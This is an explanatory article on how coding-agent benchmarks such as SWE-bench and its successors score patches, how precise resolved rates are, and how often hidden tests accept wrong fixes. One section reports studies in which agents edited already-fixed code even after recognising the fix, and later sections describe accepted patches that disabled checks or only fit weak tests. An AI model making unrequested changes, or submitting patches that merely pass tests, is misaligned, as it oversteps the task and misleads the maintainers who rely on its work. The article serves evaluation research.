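# Resolved rate as a measure of coding agents, and the limits of pass/fail grading for software patches

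## How does an issue-repair benchmark decide that a patch is a success?

A coding agent is a large language model joined to software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. Researchers and AI companies most often compare coding agents by their resolved rate, which is the share of real problem reports from software projects for which the agent produces a working fix. A fix counts as working if it passes a fixed set of automatic tests that the agent cannot access. The best-known benchmarks that grade fixes this way are SWE-bench and its two successors, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

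Programmers who work in a team keep their code in a repository, a shared store that holds the files and a history of every saved change, called a commit. Anyone who finds a fault or wants a new feature can write an issue, a report in ordinary prose, often with a few lines of code that reproduce the problem. Someone with a fix then sends a pull request, a proposal to change the code. The change itself is a patch, a list of lines to delete and add in particular files. The project's maintainers review the pull request and, if they accept it, merge it into the code. GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, stores issues and pull requests alongside the code, where anyone can read them if the project is public.

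A unit test is a small piece of code that runs one part of a program and compares the result with the expected one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from sympy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The pull request that repaired it added a line of test code that calls `kernS` on that input and checks that the answer equals 2x/(x−1). This line fails before the repair, because the function crashes, and passes afterwards.

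### From a merged pull request to a task

A merged pull request that comes with tests provides most of what a benchmark task needs: a problem, a reference solution and a way to check other solutions. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept only the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, a sign that the contributor had written tests for the fix.

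The last filter was to run the code. For each candidate the researchers took the repository as it stood before the pull request, added only the new tests, and recorded which ones passed. Then they added the rest of the pull request and ran the tests again. A candidate survived if everything installed and ran properly and at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, about one for every forty pull requests at the start. Each consists of:

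- the repository just before the fix;
- the text of the issue;
- the reference patch, meaning the pull request's own changes without its tests (often called the gold patch);
- the evaluation tests, which fail before the reference patch and pass after it (labelled FAIL_TO_PASS in SWE-bench);
- the regression tests, which pass both before and after it (PASS_TO_PASS) and serve to catch a fix that breaks something else.

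The agent receives only the repository and the issue text (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). The evaluator keeps the reference patch and both sets of tests. A copied repository may still include its later history, which contains the human fix. To keep the answer out of reach, Epoch AI deletes all history after the original issue and cuts off network access before it runs a model, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

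A contributor wrote the evaluation tests to check one particular change, not to grade other people's patches. The filter kept them because their outcome flipped, whether or not the issue mentions what they check. Jimenez and colleagues found that 40% of tasks have two or more evaluation tests, so the other 60% depend on a single one. A median of 51 further tests per task check that existing behaviour still works. Brand and Denain point out that SWE-bench Verified uses only the tests in files that the pull request's own test changes touched, rather than the project's whole test suite.

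### The scoring rule

To grade an attempt, the evaluator applies the agent's patch to the original code, puts the pull request's tests in place and runs both sets. Let $E_i$ be the evaluation tests of task $i$ and $R_i$ its regression tests. Let $t(p_i)$ equal 1 if test $t$ passes with the agent's patch $p_i$ in place, and 0 if it fails. Then the score of the task, and the resolved rate over $N$ tasks, are

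$$s_i = \prod_{t \,\in\, E_i \cup R_i} t(p_i), \qquad \text{resolved rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i .$$

A task's score is the product of its test results, each 1 or 0, so one failed test out of a hundred makes the score 0. A patch that does not apply to the code, for example because its format is wrong, also scores 0. In the first experiments, Jimenez and colleagues found that only 43% of the patches from Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, applied. Every task carries the same weight, whether its reference patch changes one line or several hundred. The official SWE-bench leaderboard shows the average score as "% Resolved".

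Even $N$ varies between evaluators. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they do not run reliably on its machines, so it averages over 484. It notes that OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Epoch AI expects its own exclusions to have a negligible effect on scores, partly because at least one earlier run by the benchmark's developers had solved 11 of the 16.

The formula counts an issue as resolved if the patch passes the tests. OpenAI said this explicitly in 2024, when it wrote that if the evaluation tests pass, "this means the edit solves the issue." This assumption can fail because some tests are weak, meaning they check less than the task requires, so some incorrect patches pass. Other tests are overspecified, meaning they require a detail that the task description leaves open, so some correct patches fail.

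### One task from issue to verdict

Jimenez and colleagues traced one attempt at a task from start to finish. The task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates software documentation. Its napoleon extension formats the lists of function parameters in the documentation, and the on/off setting `napoleon_use_param` controls how it formats them. A user reported that napoleon did not format the "Other Parameters" section properly when the setting was on. The issue included code to reproduce the fault and quoted the lines the user suspected of causing it.

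The model was SWE-Llama, which the researchers had made by training an open model, CodeLlama, on issues and their fixes from other repositories. It had to produce a patch from a single prompt rather than work as an agent. The 1,558-line prompt contained the issue, some instructions, an example of the patch format and the full text of every file that the reference patch edits. This made the task easier, because the model did not have to work out which files to change.

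SWE-Llama edited the correct function in the correct file. The reference patch makes that function check the setting first, as the function for ordinary parameters does. SWE-Llama's patch left out the check and treated the setting as always on. The user who complained might well have been satisfied, but projects with the setting off would have got the wrong output. One of the hidden tests generates documentation with the setting off and compares the result with the expected text. That test failed, so $s_i = 0$.

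Failing this patch was correct, because it would have broken other people's documentation. But it scored the same as an empty answer, even though it edited the right place and contained part of the necessary logic.

### Why there are three benchmarks

Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench because earlier coding tests consisted mostly of self-contained problems that a few lines of code could solve. SWE-bench repositories average 438,000 lines of code, while the reference patches add or remove an average of 32.8 lines across 1.7 files, so much of the difficulty is in finding the code that needs to change.

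OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified because it worried that SWE-bench scores understated what models could do. It wanted to use the benchmark to track how far its models could work autonomously, as part of its policy on dangerous capabilities, but found that some tasks were hard or impossible to solve for reasons unrelated to skill. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly drawn tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and how far the evaluation tests would rule out valid solutions. A rating of 2 or more from any reviewer disqualified a task, as did any other major flaw. This removed 68.3% of the sample and left roughly 540 tasks. OpenAI kept as many as possible of those that would take a developer over an hour, chose the others at random, and published a set of 500 in August 2024.

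OpenAI thought the filter was probably too strict. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, scored 16% on SWE-bench and 33.2% on Verified with the same harness, Agentless. A harness, or scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it tools, runs its commands and collects its patch. Part of the increase may come from an easier mix of tasks, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, most clearly in the two easiest levels. This would be expected if the review had mainly removed impossible tasks.

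Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro*, a benchmark from the company Scale AI, to address two other complaints about Verified. They considered Verified too easy, since 161 of its 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines, and they thought models had probably been trained on public code of this kind, a problem known as contamination. To reduce contamination, they built the open part of the benchmark only from repositories under licences such as the GPL, which they expected to deter companies from training on the code, and they bought private code from startups. They also excluded trivial edits. The average reference patch in Pro changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files.

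SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 tasks in three parts. The public set has 731 tasks from 11 repositories. The researchers keep another 858 tasks, from 12 different repositories, secret so that they can later check whether models have become tuned to the public ones. The last 276 come from 18 startup codebases, and Deng and colleagues publish scores on these but not the tasks. SWE-bench is all Python, but Pro's public set also covers Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation.

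SWE-bench Pro uses the same pass rule as SWE-bench but gives the agent more information. Human writers rework the original issue, commit messages and discussion into a problem statement, and add a list of requirements based partly on what the tests check. The description also names any new function or class that the tests call. Deng and colleagues say that this measures how well a model implements a change after receiving significant detail, rather than how well it copes with ambiguity. The difference between a Pro score and a Verified score therefore reflects more than the difficulty of the tasks.

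### Top scores since 2023

Jimenez and colleagues obtained the first top score, 1.96%, with Claude 2, which wrote each patch from a single prompt containing files picked by a keyword search. Scores rose quickly once models could explore the repository and run commands. SWE-agent, an early agent of this kind, reached 12.47% in March 2024, and by July 2025 mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines of Python, scored 65% on Verified.

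The best SWE-bench Verified scores rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked first on *SWE-bench Verified*, the results page of the independent testing company Vals AI, with 97.0%, or 485 of the 500 tasks.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the best result on Pro's public set in Deng and colleagues' table, at 43.6%. The same models did far worse on the commercial set, which uses private startup code. GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That starting figure is well below 43.6%, so the size of the gain depends heavily on which early measurement is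 used as the baseline.

| Date | Benchmark | System | Resolved rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench | Claude 2 with keyword search | 1.96% | Jimenez and colleagues |
| March 2024 | SWE-bench | SWE-agent | 12.47% | SWE-bench |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench | best on the leaderboard | 20% | OpenAI |
| August 2024 | Verified | GPT-4o with Agentless | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| July 2025 | Verified | mini-SWE-agent | 65% | SWE-bench |
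| February 2026 | Verified | best result to date | 80.9% | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Verified | Claude Opus 5 with mini-SWE-agent | 97.0% | Vals AI |
| 2025 | Pro, public set | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with SWE-agent | 43.6% | Deng and colleagues |
| 2026 | Pro, public set | best result to date | 80.3% | OpenAI |

The rows show little more than the trend, because both the model and the harness change from one row to the next. To compare models alone, the SWE-bench team runs them all in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. Vals AI uses the same harness for nearly all its entries.

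As scores rose, the organisations that publish them lost confidence in the benchmarks. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting Verified scores because of faulty tests and contamination. It urged other developers to stop too and recommended Pro instead. After auditing Pro, OpenAI withdrew its support for that benchmark as well and called for new ones that experienced developers would build specifically to test models. Epoch AI now labels Verified "Flawed", and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models because scores have saturated.

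## What does the resolved rate measure, and how precisely?

The resolved rate measures single, unassisted attempts. The agent cannot ask the person who reported an issue what it means, and no reviewer sends a patch back for correction. Some harnesses generate several candidate patches and submit one. The SWE-bench leaderboard lists these systems next to simple agent loops, but the evaluator grades one patch per task for both.

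### Mostly small fixes in a few projects

The annotators who screened Verified estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who knew the code. According to Brand and Denain, they put 39% of the tasks under 15 minutes, 52% between 15 minutes and an hour, and 8% between one and four hours. They put only three tasks above four hours. The reference patches change 5 lines on average in the shortest group, 14 in the next and 50 in the one-to-four-hour group.

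These time estimates may be too low. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had engineers fix four tasks from the shortest group, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the estimates, and it is unclear how well the engineers knew the code.

Brand and Denain cite an Amazon analysis that classed 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring (reorganising code without changing its behaviour). They attribute this mix to how the benchmark's developers chose the tasks. Merged pull requests with tests tend to be small, isolated repairs, and the annotators then removed issues with a vague scope. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies nearly half of the tasks, and the five largest of the twelve projects supply over 80%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

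Every task has the same weight, so the common kinds of task determine most of the score. An agent that resolved every task in the two shorter groups and no others would score about 91%. An agent that failed every task from the five smallest projects would lose only about 8 points.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, scored the 45 tasks with estimates above an hour separately. They ran several models in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved about 70% of the easier tasks but only 10 or 11 of the 45 hard ones, depending on the run. Claude Opus 5.5 solved about 95% of the easier tasks and 36 or 37 of the hard ones. The models were about 25 points apart on the easier tasks and nearly 60 apart on the hard ones. A score over all 500 tasks mostly reflects the smaller gap.

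### Leaving correct code alone

Every task in these benchmarks requires a code change, so an empty patch always scores 0. An agent that edits code in response to every issue is never penalized for it, so the resolved rate does not measure whether the agent can tell when no change is needed. This matters in real projects, where many reports are duplicates or describe faults that someone has already fixed.

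Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested this ability directly in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*. They took 200 random tasks from Verified and applied the reference patch before the agent started, so the issue described a bug that was already fixed. Agents could edit comments, documentation and tests without penalty, but the correct response was to leave the program itself unchanged. They had a working environment and the project's history, in which the latest commit was the fix.

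Five models, each running in its developer's own harness, made unnecessary changes in 35 to 65% of cases. Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the instructions for two of them and compared the results with their resolved rates on ordinary tasks, where the fault was still present.

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6: left fixed code alone | Sonnet 4.6: resolved rate | GPT-5.4 mini: left fixed code alone | GPT-5.4 mini: resolved rate |
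|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue text only | 65.0% | 72.0% | 60.5% | 60.8% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 70.0% | 36.5% | 69.0% |
| Reproduce the fault, then fix it | 65.5% | 71.5% | 47.5% | 67.5% |
| Reproduce the fault, then fix it or make no changes | 80.5% | 72.5% | 88.5% | 65.5% |

GPT-5.4 mini had resolved rates of 69.0% under one instruction and 65.5% under another, each with a margin of error of more than 6 points. When the reported bug had already been fixed, it left the code alone in 36.5% of cases under the first instruction and 88.5% under the second. Two agents could therefore have nearly the same resolved rate but behave very differently on outdated bug reports.

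The agents often recognised that the fault was gone and edited the code anyway. When instructed to reproduce the fault and then fix it, Sonnet 4.6 recognised the existing fix in 79.5% of cases but left the code alone in only 65.5%. When explicitly given the option to make no changes, it recognised the fix in 81.0% of cases and left the code alone in 80.5%. More reasoning effort made no significant difference for GPT-5.4 mini.

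Giving agents the option to make no changes can also make them more likely to leave faulty code alone. In a further experiment on 150 tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues started the agents from code that already contained a wrong fix by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano. All these tasks required a change, but Sonnet 4.6 made none in 70.7% of cases when it had only the issue text, and in 81.3% when it had the option to make no changes. For GPT-5.4 mini, the share rose from 77.3% to 93.6%.

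The figure of 35 to 65% counts any change to executable code, even a harmless one. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to classify Sonnet 4.6's behaviour, and it labelled 47.1% of the failed attempts as containing edits with no real effect, although it applied this label more often than human annotators did. Some of the unnecessary edits are therefore harmless.

### One attempt or several

The resolved rate from a single run estimates pass@1, the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed.

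To estimate them, an evaluator runs the agent $m$ times on each task and counts the successes $c$. Of the $\binom{m}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ of these attempts, $\binom{m-c}{k}$ contain only failures and $\binom{c}{k}$ contain only successes. For a single task, therefore,

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k},$$

and the benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks.

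Suppose two agents each attempt every task ten times and both have a pass@1 of 50%. Agent A always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the others. Agent B solves every task in five of its ten attempts. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts out of ten. For each of B's tasks, 10 of these choices contain only failures and 10 contain only successes. B's pass@3 is therefore 1 − 10/120, or 91.7%, and its pass^3 is 10/120, or 8.3%. For A, both figures are 50%.

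Agent B is better for a user who can try several times and recognise a good patch. Agent A is better for unattended work, at least if the user knows which half of the tasks to give it. Pass@k is optimistic in practice because it uses hidden tests, which users do not have, to identify the successful attempt.

Real agents fall between these extremes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5% for the model DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness. The stronger Devstral-2, in the minimal nano-agent harness, had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

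### Sampling error and run-to-run variation

A score is uncertain partly because 500 tasks are only a sample of the issues that an agent might face. If they were a random sample, the standard error of an 80% score would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018,$$

or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 points, either way, from 76.5% to 83.5%. This range describes how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind. It says nothing about other kinds of task, and it does not allow for grading errors. It may also be too narrow, because so many tasks come from Django and an agent that copes badly with one Django task may cope badly with others.

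Scores also change when the same agent attempts the same tasks again. Let $q_i$ be the agent's chance of resolving task $i$ in one attempt, and $\bar q$ the average of these chances. The squared standard error of a single run then splits into two parts:

$$\frac{\bar q(1-\bar q)}{N} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{Var}(q_i)}_{\text{choice of tasks}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(1-q_i)}_{\text{run-to-run variation}} .$$

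The 1.8 points above already include both parts, so adding run-to-run variation would count it twice. Repeating the run and averaging the scores reduces the second part but not the first. Only adding more tasks can reduce both.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the second part with three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training on coding tasks), and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in both nano-agent and R2E-Gym at two temperature settings, which control how much randomness enters the model's choice of words, for a total of twelve configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks of Verified, which produced 60,000 trajectories, the full records of an agent's steps on a task.

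The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, averaged 23.9%, but its runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%, so someone who ran it only once could have reported either extreme.

The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. It is a more useful measure of variation than the gap between the best and worst runs, which tends to widen as the number of runs grows. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent will differ by more than 2 points about one time in three.

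Devstral-2 in nano-agent averaged 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The full standard error at that score is about 2.2 points. Because variances add, the choice of tasks contributes about 1.9 points, which is more than the reruns contribute for this agent.

Scores varied even with the temperature set to 0, which should in theory make a model give the same output every time. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Small rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on how a server groups its requests, can change a word, which then affects everything the model writes afterwards.

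Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B on a Django task that required a new method in the `Paginator` class. At temperature 0, the runs were identical for the first 93 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Then one run produced a plan to search for the class, and the other a plan to check the source code. The first run searched a single file and put the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

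### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs needed to detect an improvement depends on its size $\delta$ and on the standard deviation between runs $\sigma$. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, the usual formula for the number of runs per agent is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} .$$

Bjarnason and colleagues report that, with the median $\sigma$ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement requires about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement requires about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. On Verified, 36 runs of two agents come to 36,000 attempts. Detecting a 5-point improvement requires only two runs of each agent, so single runs are a problem mainly for measuring the small gains that separate competing systems.

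A few runs can even put two systems in the wrong order. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task, with a continuous score instead of pass or fail. When they compared two combinations on three runs each, the weaker one ranked higher 28 to 44% of the time.

More runs make the comparison between agents more reliable on these 500 tasks, but they cannot establish that the better agent would also be better on a different 500.

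### The score belongs to a model and a harness together

The harness can change a resolved rate, although leaderboards often present the rate as a property of the model. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of one harness, Alibaba's Qwen Code. They ran each release twice on the same 50 tasks from Verified, always with the same copy of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B on their own server.

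The resolved rate varied between 23% and 39%, with a mean of 30.5%. It showed no significant upward trend, and one of the earliest releases had the highest rate. The share of tasks for which the agent produced any patch ranged from 52% to 94%, so the updates did change how the agent behaved.

Much of the movement in resolved rate from one release to the next could be noise. The first and second runs disagreed on 12.3% of task outcomes, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 points in each release's two-run average. With that much noise, thirty-five equally good releases would typically spread over about 10 points. The actual spread was 16 points, which suggests that some releases really did differ. Ben Sghaier and colleagues go too far in arguing that chance cannot explain the swings because the two runs gave similar results overall and agreed on 87.7% of task outcomes.

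To compare the effect of the harness with chance, Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hard tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. On the easier tasks, which they ran with four of the models, they could show that eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were no larger than 5 points.

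There were exceptions in both directions. With Qwen3.8-27B on the easier tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. Many of the model's answers hit a length limit, and OpenCode did not let it continue them. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent. A ranking of harnesses based on one model may therefore be wrong for another.

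Some harness effects are far too large to be chance. In the ten-run experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, to 20,480 tokens. A harness that shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

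These results suggest that the choice between mature harnesses often matters little for a capable model, but that a poor match between model and harness, or a tight context limit, can lower the score by dozens of points. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the name and version of the harness. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, scores improved significantly, so it re-evaluated key models and removed the older results from its default graph.

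### Comparing two systems task by task

Two systems that attempt the same benchmark face the same easy and hard tasks. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), an evaluation on a revised version of SWE-bench Pro, differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in outcomes, while the model explained 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. All the variation between tasks stays in the error margin when two overall scores are compared, but comparing results task by task removes much of it.

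O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, compared two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and O'Connor's own SPELL, using GPT-5.4 in both. In SPELL, the model writes the program that controls its next steps. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, SPELL solved 171 tasks and mini-SWE-agent solved 168.

| | mini-SWE-agent solved | mini-SWE-agent failed |
|---|---|---|
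| SPELL solved | 155 | 16 |
| SPELL failed | 13 | 116 |

The 155 tasks that both solved and the 116 that neither solved cannot show which is better. That leaves 29 tasks. If the harnesses were equally good, each of these would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 13 is

$$p = 2\sum_{j=16}^{29}\binom{29}{j}\frac{1}{2^{29}} \approx 0.711 .$$

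This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. A split at least this uneven would occur about 71% of the time by chance, so the result gives no reason to prefer either harness. For a $p$ below 0.05, the 29 tasks would have had to split at least 21 to 8, a difference of 13 tasks or 4.3 points.

SPELL scored 1 point higher, with a standard error of about 1.8 points on the difference, so a real gap of 3 or 4 points remains possible. Treating the scores as two independent samples would have given a standard error of about 4 points.

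This extra precision can change the conclusion. O'Connor also ran both harnesses on 80 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, where mini-SWE-agent solved 44 and SPELL solved 36. Both solved 35, mini-SWE-agent alone solved 9, and SPELL alone solved 1, which gives a $p$ of 0.0215. Comparing the totals as independent samples would have given a $p$ of about 0.2, too high to show a significant difference.

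*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same test to the official Verified leaderboard as of 30 July 2026. Among the top thirty entries, none of the 29 pairs of adjacent entries differed significantly. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 of the 500 tasks could distinguish between them. The ranking still gives some information about entries that are further apart. Of all 435 pairs in the top thirty, 194 differed significantly, although only 41 did after a correction for the large number of tests.

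If each system is run once, a lead of five tasks or fewer cannot be significant at the 5% level under this test. Even if the leader solved every task its rival solved and five more, $p$ would be 0.0625. The smallest lead that can be significant is six tasks, or 1.2 points on Verified. The top three models on Vals AI's final results page scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, so first and third place are only four tasks apart.

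A statistically significant difference between single runs of two systems doesn't show that one is generally better, because either might have had a lucky run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating agents, warns that such a test describes the two runs and not the methods behind them. When Liu and Han had several runs of a harness, they averaged each task's results across the runs and then compared the harnesses task by task. This reduces the influence of a lucky run and still accounts for the tasks' difficulty.

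## How often do tests accept a wrong patch?

Long before SWE-bench, researchers in automated program repair found that a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. Their systems made many small changes to a faulty program, ran its tests on each version and kept the versions that passed. The resolved rate counts patches that researchers in this field call plausible, meaning that they pass all the tests. These researchers call a patch correct only if it fixes the fault without breaking anything else.

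Far more patches can pass the tests than are correct. The developers of GenProg, a program repair system, reported that it fixed 55 of 105 faults. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found a correct patch for only 2. For 37 of the 55, none of the reported patches produced the right output on the existing tests. They were accepted because some of the checks only tested whether the program exited normally. Of the 110 patches that did produce the right output, 104 amounted to deleting the functionality that contained the fault.

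Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that could only remove or disable code. It found plausible patches for 27 faults, compared with GenProg's 18. When they reran GenProg with added tests that exposed its wrong patches, it produced no patches.

Repair systems of this kind searched for a patch using the same tests that their developers then used to judge it. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, pointed out that this evaluation cannot distinguish a correct patch from one that merely fits the tests. Before their study, researchers seldom judged repair systems by whether their patches were correct, according to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020).

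SWE-bench hides its tests, so an agent cannot fit its patch to them. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) notes that the older findings may therefore not apply to SWE-bench. However, a wrong patch can still pass if the tests miss the mistake.

### Code that no test runs, and behaviour that no test checks

A test misses a fault if it doesn't run the faulty code with an input that triggers the fault, or if it doesn't check a result that the fault changes.

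Tests sometimes accept a wrong patch because they never run the faulty code. Wang and colleagues describe a patch for sympy that tries to catch a `SympifyError` without defining that name. Any input that reached this line would crash the program, but no test included such an input.

Tests can miss whole parts of a feature. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Pro. The task was to make Navidrome, a music server, store the paths of each album's image files in a new database column. The patch by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol added the field to the program but never created the column, so the program could not save albums properly. The only evaluation test scans a folder and checks that the result lists `cover.jpg`, which requires no database. Tests ran only 6.7% of the lines that the patch added. The project already had tests that this patch would have failed, but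 the benchmark does not use them. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro also found tests with low coverage.

In other cases the tests run the faulty code but don't check the behaviour that is wrong. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django. The requested change is for Django to start the command-line client of the PostgreSQL database system with Python's `subprocess.run` function and pass the password in the environment variable `PGPASSWORD`. Environment variables can hold only text, so the reference patch converts the password with `str(passwd)`.

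Agents submitted 25 patches that did not convert the password to text. This makes no difference if the password is already text, but Python raises an error if it is a number such as 123456. The original test runs the faulty line with the password `secret` and checks that `secret` arrives, so all 25 patches pass. They failed when Yu, Cao and colleagues added a test with a numeric password.

A coverage tool, which records the lines that a test runs, would not have found this gap, because the test did run the line. The example also shows that it can be hard to decide whether a patch is wrong. Yu, Cao and colleagues' summary of the issue does not mention numeric passwords. They treat the conversion in the reference patch as a requirement, but another reader might see it as an optional precaution.

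### Comparing accepted patches with the reference patch

The most direct way to find false acceptances is to read the patches. Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) did this in *SWE-Bench+* for SWE-agent with GPT-4, which had officially resolved 286 of the 2,294 SWE-bench tasks (12.47%). They kept the 251 patches whose logs confirmed that every test had passed. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the reference patch, and the whole team discussed disagreements.

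They attributed 78 of the 251 acceptances (31%) to weak tests. Of these 78 patches, 32 were incorrect, 37 were incomplete, and 9 changed different files or functions from the reference patch. They set aside another 82 because the issue or its comments contained the solution. The remaining 91 patches gave a corrected score of 3.97%.

Weak tests account for less than half of the drop in the agent's resolved rate from 12.47% to 3.97%. Removing only the 78 patches that weak tests accepted would have lowered the rate by 3.4 points, to about 9%. Leaked solutions account for another 3.6 points, and the 35 patches without confirming logs account for the remaining 1.5.

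Some of the 78 may also be correct, since a fix can be valid even if it is in a different file from the reference patch. One of Aleithan and colleagues' examples of an incorrect fix is also doubtful. The task was to let Django's `OrderedSet` be iterated in reverse. They fault the agent's patch because it reverses only the keys of the underlying dictionary, while the reference patch reverses the dictionary itself. In Python, however, iterating over a dictionary in reverse produces exactly its keys in reverse order.

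On SWE-bench Verified, the same agent had 112 accepted patches. Aleithan and colleagues judged 25 of them (22%) incorrect or incomplete.

Wang and colleagues tried to make such judgments by running the code. They took the 877 patches with which three agents had passed tasks in Verified, and first ran all of each project's tests rather than only the files that SWE-bench uses. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passes, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points on average.

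They then used their tool PatchDiff to look for other differences in behaviour. It traces which functions lead from the project's tests to the changed code. For up to ten of these functions, it prompts GPT-4o mini to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It keeps a test only if the test passes all 20 runs with one patch and fails at least one of 20 runs with the other.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. A difference does not prove an error, because two correct patches can behave differently where the issue leaves a choice open. Wang and colleagues therefore examined 77 of the 260 by hand:

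| Judgment | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Certainly correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Impossible to decide | 51 | 66.2% |

One of the wrong patches was for a bug in sympy's `Point2D`, which rejected ordinary coordinates as imaginary, but only when automatic evaluation was off. The agent disabled the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode, which stopped the false errors but also made sympy accept coordinates that really were imaginary. Half of the 22 wrong patches similarly fixed the reported issue but broke something else.

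In one undecidable case, the plotting library matplotlib crashed when a user tried to save a figure object to a file. With the agent's repair, a reloaded figure lacks its canvas, the object that draws it, which the reference repair preserves. The issue does not specify whether the canvas should be preserved.

Extending the 28.6% to all 260 differing patches, and adding 23 wrong patches that only the projects' own tests had exposed, gives an estimate for all accepted patches:

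$$\frac{0.286 \times 260 + 23}{877} \approx 0.11 .$$

About 11% of accepted patches were therefore wrong, which inflated the three agents' scores by 6.4 points on average. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 8 to 14%. The undecided patches add more uncertainty, because the estimate counts them all as correct. If they were all wrong, the share would be about 31%.
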